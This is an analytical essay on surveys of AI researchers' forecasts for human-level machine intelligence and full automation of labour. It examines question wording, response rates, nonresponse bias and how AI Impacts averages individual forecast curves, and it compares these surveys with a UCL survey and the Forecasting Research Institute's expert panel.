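The same effect appeared in the earlier surveys. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians before any curve-fitting. The median answer was 40 years when respondents were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, but 30% when they were asked for its probability in 40 years. (The team had meant to ask about 50 years, but made a typing error that later surveys kept for consistency.) In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that fixed-probabilities wording made the predicted wait 57% shorter. That figure seems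 to be a regression coefficient for the logarithm of the wait, −0.57, read directly as a percentage. The correct conversion gives a reduction of about 43% (calculated). Zhang and colleagues also warn that the result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made.

The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Walsh used only the fixed-probabilities wording, which gives earlier dates, while the 2061 and 2060 estimates combine both wordings. The 2016 figure most comparable with theirs is therefore 2057, which Grace and colleagues compared with Walsh's results.

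The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The full report also gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016, but 2138 matches the 122 years in the original paper.

Respondents also put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. It should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have made them more cautious. The HLMI question also included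 an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL question lacked.

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 26 years later. The FAOL figures come from only 97 and 202 people, so part of the 26-year shift may be chance. Still, someone who saw only the FAOL answers would conclude that researchers had become much more pessimistic about progress.

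By comparison, leaving the AGI group out of Müller and Bostrom's survey moves its median by eight to ten years, and correcting the 2016 author survey for the regions of its nonrespondents moves the date by about one year. The 44-year gap between the forecasts of respondents from Asia and North America is on the same scale as the wording effects, but the overall date could shift that far only if a survey replaced one group entirely with the other.

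## The 2023 and 2024 surveys of authors at six venues

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach at those two conferences and four more venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the AAAI conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). The number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace groups ICLR with NeurIPS and ICML as the top machine learning conferences. She ranks AAAI and IJCAI slightly lower but notes that they cover a wider range of AI.

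The six venues still leave out people who publish only at more specialized conferences, such as those in computational linguistics. Grace and colleagues mention a separate 2022 survey of that field with a target population of 6,323.

### From 21,800 names to 2,650 finished surveys

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022, then looked for email addresses in those papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. They report how many people remained at each later step.

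| Step | Number | Share of names (calculated) | Share of working addresses (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names collected | about 21,800 | 100% | |
| Addresses found | 20,066 | 92% | |
| Working addresses (after 1,607 failures) | 18,459 | 85% | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15% | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 12% | 14% |

The reported response rate of 15% is the number of people who answered at least one question divided by the number of working addresses. Dividing by the number of names instead gives 13%, and counting only finished surveys gives 14%. Qualtrics, the survey software, apparently labeled a survey "finished" if the respondent reached the last question, so a finished survey may still have unanswered questions.

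The response rate among people with working addresses is a reasonable measure of how well the invitation worked. The full list of names is a better denominator for measuring how much of the author list is missing from the results, because about 3,300 people, more than the number who responded, had no working address and so no chance to answer. Many of them may have been students whose university accounts had closed, but this is a guess. Some of the working addresses presumably belonged to accounts that nobody checked.

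The choice of response rate makes little difference to the worst-case limits. The averaged forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. With a response rate of 15%, the average probability among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. With 13%, the range for everyone on the list is about 6% to 94% (both ranges are calculated).

Whether to count people who didn't finish the survey matters more when comparing years. The response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 if it includes everyone who answered any questions, but rose from 12.5% to 14% (calculated) if it includes only people who finished. This is because 95% of the 2023 respondents finished, compared with 73% the year before. The team had changed the order of the questions, and a $50 reward may have encouraged people to finish.

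As in earlier years, each person received only some of the questions. After cleaning, the team had 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Nobody was supposed to get both questions, so these forecasts came from 2,488 people, or 13.5% of the working addresses (calculated). The other 290 respondents either gave no forecast or gave one the team couldn't use, such as one with lower probabilities for later years.

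Grace and colleagues consider 15% normal for a survey of this size. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. AI Impacts also compares its rate with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues got in a 2025 survey that recruited AI researchers in similar ways. These comparisons are reasonable evidence that the team recruited well, but they don't show whether the respondents were typical.

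### The reward pilot

AI Impacts ran a small experiment before deciding whether to pay everyone. According to its summary page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts put the 20,066 addresses in random order and offered the first 1,003 people $50 for taking the survey and the next 1,003 nothing. It invited both groups on October 11. Four days later it decided to pay all respondents and wrote to the other 18,060 addresses.

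Grace and colleagues say that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but they don't report either rate. The difference was probably not due to chance. If about one person in ten had responded in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points (calculated). Without the two rates, readers can't tell how much of the final 15% response rate was due to the money and how much to the advance notice and repeated reminders.

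The final response rates of the two groups wouldn't show the effect of the reward either, because AI Impacts extended the offer to the unpaid group after the pilot. Only the responses from the first four days give a clean comparison, and they might overstate the effect if unpaid people would have responded later without the reward.

The pilot groups were too small to show whether payment also changed the forecasts. AI Impacts assigned the groups at random, so any difference in their average forecasts beyond chance would come from the extra people who responded because of the reward. If 100 people responded without payment and 150 with it, a third of the paid respondents would be extra. If those 50 people gave HLMI a probability 12 percentage points lower than the others did, the paid group's average would be only 4 points lower. With a standard deviation of 30 points for individual answers,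 the standard error of that difference would also be about 4 points, so the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Grace suggests a stronger version of the experiment in the FAQ, paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. This could be affordable if AI Impacts invited fewer people. At $50 each, 2,778 respondents would cost at most about $139,000, and Grace mentions $100,000. For $120,000, AI Impacts could instead pay 1,200 people $100 each. Nobody knows whether the higher reward would double the response rate to 30%, but if it did, AI Impacts would need to invite only 4,000 authors, chosen at random. The random error would be about 1.5 times as large, but the share of invited authors who don't respond would fall from 85% to 70%. I think this would be a good trade, because random error is already small in a survey of this size.

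### Authors who published at several venues

People who publish at NeurIPS often publish at ICLR too, so author lists from six venues overlap far more than lists from two. Grace and colleagues give figures for the 3,270 people who opened the survey, including the 492 who answered no questions.

| Where they had published | People who opened the survey |
| --- | --- |
| NeurIPS or ICML, but none of the added venues (calculated) | 1,366 |
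| Both an original and an added venue | 529 |
| Added venues only | 1,375 |
| Total | 3,270 |

These people had published at an average of 1.3 venues. Adding up the six venue lists would therefore give about 4,250 entries, 980 more than the number of people (calculated). The 529 people in the middle row account for at least 529 of the extra entries. Most of the rest would come from people who had published at two venues in the same row, such as NeurIPS and ICML.

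AI Impacts counted each author once, which avoids the double-counting problem in Müller and Bostrom's total. Adding up the venue lists would have given extra weight to authors with papers at more than one venue. If each of the 980 extra entries belonged to a different person, people with papers at two venues would make up 30% of the people but 46% of the entries. If their probability of HLMI by 2047 were also 10 points higher than everyone else's, counting by entry would raise the average by 1.6 points. The averaged forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two points a year, so the 50% date would move roughly a year earlier.

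Grace and colleagues don't explain how they found and removed duplicates. They must have linked most names across venues, since they could count venues per person, but matching names can produce two kinds of error. An author who appears as "J. Smith" in one paper and "Jane Smith" in another could be on the list twice, perhaps with two addresses. Two researchers with the same name could share one entry, and one of them would never get an invitation. Both errors probably have little effect on the response rate. For example, if 400 of the working addresses were second addresses for people already on the list, and nobody answered twice, the rate would be 15.4% instead of 15.0%.

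They also don't publish response rates for each venue, and the figures allow only a rough comparison of the original and added venues. In 2022 the two survey teams together had addresses for about 8,500 NeurIPS and ICML authors. If the 2023 list contained the same number, 22% of them opened the survey, compared with 12% of the people who had published only at the added venues (calculated). But these conferences were growing, and if the number had risen by 36% to about 11,600, the two groups would have opened the survey at the same rate. Authors at the original venues may have been more willing to open it, perhaps because some remembered the earlier surveys.

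The paper reports that 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. That is 1,895 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, so the share among the 2,778 who responded could differ slightly.

### Whether the wider list explains the earlier dates

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. A fall of 13 years in little more than a year was surprising because the 2022 survey had found almost no change since 2016. AI Impacts had also added venues to its list, and one possible explanation is that authors at those venues expected HLMI sooner.

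Grace and colleagues tested this by splitting the 2023 answers by venue.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| Change | 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |
| Difference between venues within the 2023 survey | 0.25 years | 6.3 years |

The paper doesn't make clear which group expected the milestones sooner. It also describes the comparison in two ways, once as the original venues against the added ones and once as the original venues against the full sample. If the 0.25 years is the difference between the original and added venues, including the added venues moved the overall HLMI date by only about 0.1 years, because they made up 42% of the full sample. If it is the difference between the original venues and the full sample, including the added venues moved the date by 0.25 years.

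On either reading, the wider list accounts for at most about three months of the 13-year fall, and at most about six years of the 48-year fall for FAOL. It could even have made the dates slightly later and hidden part of the fall.

The FAOL difference may be partly due to chance, since it comes from 774 forecasts that vary enormously, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Of the 38 milestones the team compared in this way, all but three differed by less than seven months. The exceptions were FAOL, beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years). A few larger gaps are to be expected with only about 250 answers per task.

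Random error can't explain the whole HLMI shift either. The team compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who received the fixed-probabilities wording, using a test that trims the most extreme answers. The average wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 17 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, but the interval was wider, from 13 to 62 years. Part of the FAOL fall may be a return from the unusually late 2022 estimate.

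A change in the regional mix is another possible explanation, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia still expected HLMI earlier than the rest, by 11 years in 2023. But even a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample since 2022 would have brought the overall date forward by only about two years (calculated).

The most likely explanation is that researchers changed their minds. ChatGPT launched during the 14 months between the surveys, and there was much public argument about AI. A different kind of selection could also have contributed, since the reward and the new public interest may have attracted people who would have ignored the email a year earlier. The venue comparison can't rule this out, because it includes only people who responded.

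### How averaging the curves produces a date

The date of 2047 is neither a median nor an average of the dates that people gave. The smooth curve that the team fits to each person's three answers belongs to the gamma family, which gives the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years as:

*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*)] × ∫₀ᵗ *s*^(*k*−1) e^(−*s*/θ) d*s*

Here *k* controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. Two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the team picks the curve that comes closest. It then averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

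*F̄*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

The reported date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

This method limits each person's influence. With 1,714 forecasts, one extremely late answer can lower the average for any year by at most 0.06 percentage points (calculated). The team could therefore replace "never" with 100 million years and find that the exact number made no difference. One such answer would have added about 58,000 years to an average of dates.

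But every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so none can represent the view of someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving at some point and a 40% chance of never arriving. The team can only approximate this view with a curve that rises very slowly.

Other ways of pooling the answers would give different dates. One is to take the median probability in each year instead of the average. Suppose five people give HLMI a 90%, 70%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance by some year. The average is 44% and the median is 30%, so the median curve would probably reach 50% later. With a different set of answers, it could reach 50% sooner. Zhang and colleagues' method of pooling moved the date from the 2016 survey by only three years, but the effect may not be the same size for the 2023 survey.

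AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the next survey in the series, links to an open-source reanalysis of the 2023 answers. The original team has also released the anonymized answers, so anyone can try a different method.

If HLMI and FAOL are really the same event, there is a case for averaging all the forecasts, and the results Grace and colleagues published show how much this would change the estimate. The HLMI curve is at 50% in 2047. The FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so in 2047 it must be between 10% and 50%. Weighting the two questions equally would give a combined probability for 2047 of between 30% and 50% (calculated). Weighting by the number of forecasts would give between 38% and 50%.

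The true figure is probably near the bottom of each range, because 2047 is only ten years after the FAOL curve reaches 10%. The combined date for a 50% chance would then be well after 2047 but before 2116. Quoting 2047 without mentioning FAOL therefore matters much more than adding four venues to the list.

The team also combines the two wordings by averaging their probabilities in each year, rather than the dates at which they reach 50%. The combined curve therefore reaches 50% after 24 years, slightly less than the midpoint of the 17 and 34 years for the separate wordings.

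### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues responded. AI Impacts calls this "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The word "largest" is almost certainly the mistake. Someone may have copied it from a description of the 2023 survey, since AI Impacts had used nearly the same words about that survey in the FAQ and had called it probably the biggest ever when announcing its results. A later survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the 2023 survey, or about 4,250 (calculated).

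The number of respondents probably fell because the response rate was lower, not because fewer people were invited. The 2024 team gave people a link to explain why they were declining, and Grace writes that only a handful used it "out of tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000 people were invited, the 1,580 respondents represent a response rate of at most 8% (calculated), compared with 15% in 2023.

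The fall in the response rate from 15% to 8% would by itself barely increase the bias. If respondents give HLMI a probability 10 points higher than nonrespondents for some year, the identity for averages puts the survey's average 8.5 points too high at a response rate of 15% and 9.2 points too high at 8%. The greater danger is that the difference between the two groups may grow, for example if people with a strong interest in AI's future keep responding while others lose patience with a yearly survey. The smaller sample also increases random error, by about a third if the same share of respondents answered each question in both years.

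Repeat respondents are a bigger issue than in earlier comparisons, because the surveys were only about a year apart and many authors publish every year. The two surveys received 4,358 responses, but these could have come from as few as 2,778 people, if everyone who answered in 2024 had also answered in 2023. A more realistic guess assumes that half of the 2023 respondents published at the six venues again and that 24% of those responded, the same rate as when the 2019 team wrote to earlier respondents. On those assumptions, about 330 people answered both surveys, or 21% of the 2024 sample.

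If the same person's answers in the two years again have a correlation of 0.6, the overlap in respondents lowers the variance of the change between 2023 and 2024 by about 9% compared with surveying entirely different people (calculated). It raises the variance of the combined average of both years by about 9%, so the 4,358 responses would carry about as much information as 4,000 independent ones.

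## Whether researchers who did not answer hold different views

For every researcher who responded to the 2023 author survey, more than five others with working email addresses did not (calculated). The survey team had no forecasts from these nonrespondents, but it could find out who some of them were.

### What the team looked up

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They searched public sources for each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD starting year and sector (industry or academia). Some entries were best guesses.

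They report the results on two scales. For women and people in industry, they compare the group's share of respondents with its share of nonrespondents. For highly cited authors and people in Asia, they compare the group's chance of responding with the base rate for everyone invited. The last column of the table converts all four results to response rates.

| Group | Published figure | Response rate, if 15% overall (calculated) |
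| --- | --- | --- |
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |

The AI Impacts FAQ gives women's participation as 66% of the base rate, but that figure compares respondents with nonrespondents. Relative to the base rate among everyone invited, it is 0.66 / (0.15 × 0.66 + 0.85), or 70%. The error makes little difference here because nonrespondents are 85% of the people invited, so they are close to the base rate.

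Some of the differences could be partly due to chance. Women made up only about one in ten of each sample, and if they were 11% of the nonrespondents, the gap between the samples is about twice its standard error (calculated). But the 2016 comparison showed differences in the same direction for women, highly cited authors and people who had studied in Asia, so the pattern is probably real.

### What the differences do to the date

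If one group of researchers responds less often than the others, the survey's average date is off by the shortfall in that group's share of the sample, multiplied by the gap between its average date and the others'.

Region is the one trait for which Grace and colleagues report a clear gap in dates. Of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts they sort by region, 624 had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, and this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up 39% of the sample. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the base rate, they made up 39 / 0.84, or 46%, of the people invited. Restoring them to that share changes the average date by:

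(0.46 − 0.39) × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years earlier

So the correction would move the date for a 50% chance of HLMI from 2047 to about 2046. It is almost the same size as the correction for 2016, when the gap between regions was much larger but the samples differed less.

The calculation treats the reported date as a simple average, although the team reads it off an averaged curve. It also assumes that researchers from Asia who didn't respond expect the same dates as those who did. And it may mix up two groups. In the paper, Grace and colleagues apply the 84% to "people in Asia", but the 11-year gap is for people who studied there. Someone with a degree from Beijing and a job in California is only in the second group. In the FAQ, Grace applies the 84% to people who were undergraduates in Asia, which would make the calculation consistent. If the paper's wording is the accurate one, and people who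 had left Asia responded at the normal rate, the correction would be smaller than 0.8 years.

Participation differed most between industry and academia, but the paper does not give separate HLMI dates for them. Grace and colleagues say only that most of the traits had no statistically significant link with respondents' answers about HLMI. Suppose 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry and people in industry expected HLMI ten years earlier than academics. Industry's share of the sample would then be about ten percentage points too low, and the survey's HLMI date would be about one year too late (calculated).

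Citations and time in the field had no significant effect on the dates either, but these tests were weak. For citations, the team split about 230 respondents into four groups of 53 to 63. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the top and bottom groups has a standard error of nearly 6 points, or about three years on the averaged curve (calculated). A real gap of five years could easily go unnoticed. Even so, if researchers with at least 1,000 citations made up 25% of respondents, they would be 36% of those invited, and a five-year gap would shift the average by only about half a year.

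Women were less likely than men to expect extremely good or extremely bad outcomes from HLMI. This affects the survey's results on risk, but Grace and colleagues report that men and women did not differ in when they expected HLMI.

### Opinions that nobody can look up

These corrections are small because the groups mostly expect similar dates. The distortion could be much larger if willingness to respond depended directly on a person's expected date. Most authors' expected dates aren't available online.

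By the identity for averages, with 15% responding, the true average would be ten years later than the survey's if nonrespondents expected HLMI about 12 years (10 / 0.85) later than respondents. A 12-year difference is large but not absurd. It is about the same as the gap between respondents who studied in Asia and the rest, and smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings of the question. The worst-case bound on the median can't rule it out at this response rate.

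This table shows what patterns of responses would produce such a gap. Suppose half of all authors expect HLMI early, half expect it late, and the two groups' average dates are 40 years apart. The overall response rate is 15% in every row.

| Early half responding | Late half responding | Survey average too early by (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 15% | 0 years |
| 18% | 12% | 4 years |
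| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 22.5% | 7.5% | 10 years |

The imbalance in the second row is roughly the same as the one between academics and people in industry. An imbalance of that size between early and late forecasters would move the average by four years, several times the correction for region. An error of ten years would require a threefold difference in willingness to respond.

There is very little direct evidence about which row is closest to the truth. Müller and Bostrom pleaded with 28 nonrespondents to answer, and three did. The 2019 team could compare the earlier forecasts of only 49 repeat respondents with those of the full 2016 sample.

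Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said "a lot". The paper doesn't report whether those who disagreed thought their own forecasts were earlier or later than their colleagues'. If nearly all of them had said earlier, that would have suggested that respondents expected HLMI sooner than non-respondents did, although researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think.

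AI Impacts could make another check with data it may already have. Researchers who respond only after several reminders probably resemble nonrespondents more than those who respond at once do. The team sent at least four reminders in 2023, so it could compare the HLMI dates forecast by people who answered the first email with those forecast by people who answered the last. If the late responders expected HLMI much later, the people who never responded probably did too. If the forecasts were the same, that would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't show what people who object to such surveys on principle expect.

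### How much a low response rate proves

As soon as the results appeared in January 2024, a commenter called lilly challenged the 15% response rate under a forum post by Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. She argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and that they may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. She also cited a general view that response rates below about 70% raise concerns about nonresponse bias, and noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for more than 60%.

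Almost every survey of AI timelines fails that standard. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group, with a response rate of 65%, is one of the few groups that would pass. Its high response rate makes the results good evidence of what one conference audience thought, but that audience did not represent the field well.

*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, 2008) reviewed 59 studies with some information about the people who hadn't responded. The response rate was a weak predictor of nonresponse bias, which varied a great deal between questions within the same survey. Most of those surveys had response rates much higher than 15%, so the finding may not carry over fully to surveys of AI researchers.

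The example of early and late forecasters shows why response rate and bias are only weakly linked. If the early half is twice as likely to respond, it supplies two thirds of the answers whether the overall response rate is 15% or 60%, and the average is wrong by the same number of years. A high response rate does limit how much the two halves can differ. At 80%, even if everyone in the early half responds, 60% of the late half must respond too, so the ratio can't exceed 1.7. At 15%, the ratio has no limit, because it's possible that nobody in the late half responds. A low response rate therefore makes a large bias possible, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

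Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered lilly by asking how large the bias could plausibly be. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If people worried about risk were three times as likely to respond, he wrote, the true share might be only 20%. But he found even a twofold effect implausible, because the invitation was about progress in AI and the largest demographic differences were only about 1.5 to one. A 1.5-to-one effect would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

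This is a sensible way to argue about a bias that nobody can measure, but Christiano was probably too quick to dismiss a twofold effect. If one half of the field responds at 20% and the other at 10%, the correlation between a person's view and responding is only 0.14 (calculated). Many attitudes correlate with behavior that strongly. He was also discussing risk, not dates. The differences between questions in Groves and Peytcheva's studies suggest that a survey that is fair on risk could still be skewed on dates.

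Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. In *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she explained that she generally doesn't respond when strangers email asking her to do more work. She expected the respondents to include more junior people, with less email, and more people who are "keen to have their voices heard". The citation figures support her first guess, though seniority seems to have had little effect on the dates people predicted. The team couldn't look up people's motives to check her second guess. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, a gap in the sampling frame that a higher response rate wouldn't fill.

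Lilly also proposed a smaller survey with a $100 reward. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". She gave no figures, and lilly doubted that the drop was statistically significant. Still, Grace's reply makes it much less likely that a bigger reward would double the response rate.

### Which of Grace's replies apply to dates

In AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ, Grace responds at length to the charge that people worried about AI are overrepresented. Most of her replies concern the survey's results on extinction, and some are weaker when applied to its timeline forecasts.

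Grace points out that the invitation was vague. It described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people couldn't easily decide whether to respond based on their views about extinction. But that phrase comes close to revealing the question about HLMI. Someone who considers such forecasts a waste of time could have guessed that the survey would ask for them and deleted the email. The invitation also linked to earlier surveys in the series. Grace defends the links by noting that the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about timelines and doesn't mention extinction. This is a good defense of the risk results, but anyone who followed the link learned that the survey was about timelines.

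Grace's point about dropout applies to both subjects. Almost all respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question skipped most often was about the number of years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and 90% still answered it. So bias from people leaving halfway must be small. Grace also argues that if many people had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more would have quit on reaching them. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who reached those questions had already spent time on the survey and would receive $50 for finishing it. The 15,189 people with working addresses who never opened the survey (calculated) had not spent any time on it.

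Critics also suspect that the organizers' names attract sympathizers. The 2023 invitation listed the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts, and lilly thought that people familiar with earlier surveys would be more likely to respond. In 2022, Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about advanced AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before further reminders, and she could not distinguish any effect of the affiliations from noise. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people responded. A logo that attracted 20 enthusiasts and put off 20 skeptics would leave the response rate unchanged but make the average date earlier. AI Impacts would need to compare the forecasts under each logo to rule this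 out.

The best evidence on dates comes from a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to when HLMI would be developed. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% answered "a great deal". Suppose that people who had thought about it a great deal were three times as likely to respond as everyone else and expected HLMI 20 years earlier. They would make up 2.7% of the people invited, and their extra weight in the sample would make the average date about one year too early (calculated). People with a special interest in timelines therefore can't account for an error of ten years unless their views are extreme.

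Milder interest could still matter because more people have it. The FAQ relies on a similar question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, to which 10.3% answered "a great deal". In an appendix table, however, 1,113 people answered either "a lot" or "a great deal", which would be about 40% of all respondents. The table may contain an error. It shows 71% of this group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, so the group's median should also be above 10%, but another table gives it as 5%.

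Grace's strongest reply applies only to risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of such machines gave a median 5% probability of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample, so people with a strong prior interest in the subject can't be responsible for that figure. Dates could be tested the same way by comparing HLMI forecasts from people who had and hadn't thought much about timing, but neither the paper nor the FAQ includes that comparison.

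Two of the twelve people who used the link in the 2024 survey to explain why they were declining gave reasons connected with their opinions. One objected that such research might lead to campaigns to slow AI down, and the other that it might draw attention away from present risks to "long-term" ones. Neither objection is about when HLMI will arrive, and twelve answers are far too few to describe the people who declined.

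### A larger survey with different organizers

If recognizable organizers distort a survey, a different team should get different answers. A group at University College London (UCL) with no connection to AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group found 165,226 people who had written papers on the preprint site arXiv, emailed a random sample of 99,516 an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment.

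They report a response rate of 7.6%, compared with Grace's figure of 4%. Both follow from the published counts, but the higher rate includes everyone who started the survey, while the lower includes only the 4,260 people whose answers the team analyzed. The fairest comparison would count respondents the same way in both surveys.

| Share of emails sent (calculated) | 2023 author survey | UCL survey |
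| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened or started the survey | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Counted in the results | 13.8% | 4.3% |

The 2023 author survey did two to about three times better on every measure. Grace's comparison of 15% with 4% makes the gap look slightly larger, because her 15% excludes addresses that didn't work, while O'Donovan and colleagues don't say how many of theirs failed. She also criticized the UCL survey for discarding 20% of completed forms and lacking transparency about its population. The 2026 paper largely answers both points. The team analyzed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, and the paper names the four subject categories from which the team took the authors.

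Even a 4% response rate isn't unusually low for an email survey of researchers. IOP Publishing contacted 30,570 researchers for *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) and received 348 responses, or 1.1% (calculated).

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey. They note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk, and they object to treating researchers as experts who can put probabilities on future events. These objections mainly concern the questions and would apply even if everyone had responded. The team accepts that its own respondents probably selected themselves to some extent too.

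The UCL survey can't be used to check the HLMI date, because respondents weren't asked for one. They were asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 51% agreed, but the question had no timeline, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. The two surveys can be compared a little on harms, and their results there are fairly similar. False information was the most common concern in both. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents chose it, and in the 2023 survey, 86% rated it a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that only 3% of UCL respondents named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most. This doesn't contradict the 2023 results, since a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

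The two samples probably differ most by region. Among the UCL respondents who named a country, 11% worked in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China, though China very likely has far more AI authors. The UCL survey was in English and came from a British university, which may have made British researchers more willing to respond. A similar imbalance would affect a survey of timelines. If only 20% of the 2023 respondents had studied in Asia instead of 39%, the HLMI date would have been about two years later (calculated).

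## The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruits experts to a standing panel and sends them new questions about once a month, whereas AI Impacts and the UCL team each drew up a list of researchers and invited them to fill in one survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI built its panel, which it calls LEAP. The panel started in June 2025, and FRI plans to run it for at least three years.

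Each round of questions, or wave, has five or six forecasts, usually on one theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarizes Wave 9, which dealt with catastrophes and cybercrime and closed on June 10, 2026. Wave 10 opened six days later with questions about health, wealth and life satisfaction, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Besides experts, the panel includes members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

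### Whom FRI invited

FRI wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It therefore chose people for their prominence or their employer, and looked for them in four categories:

- Computer scientists: the 200 most-cited authors in AI, the 100 most-cited among those earlier in their careers, and lead authors of the highest-rated papers at NeurIPS and ICLR.
- Economists: much-cited authors on technology, growth and AI, and members of an existing panel of prominent US economists.
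- Industry professionals: contributors to leading AI models, and randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- Policy researchers: up to five randomly chosen research staff at each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programs.

Too few of these people took part, so FRI more than doubled the list. The additions included attendees of conferences on the economics of AI and more staff from think tanks with low response rates. This enlarged the panel but did not capture the views of those who had already ignored the invitation.

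| Category when invited | Initial list | Full list | Completed at least one survey | Share of full list (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer scientists | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry professionals | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy researchers | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total (calculated) | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Murphy and colleagues report how many people completed a survey, but not how many accepted the invitation. Elsewhere they put the number of completions at 339, which is 59 more than in the table. The extra people probably came mostly from recommendations. FRI asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which brought in 172 more candidates. In total, 339 of about 4,185 people took part, or 8% (calculated).

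That is about half the response rate of the 2023 author survey, although FRI pays much better. An expert gets $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. But FRI also asks for much more time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or almost nine hours over twelve waves (calculated).

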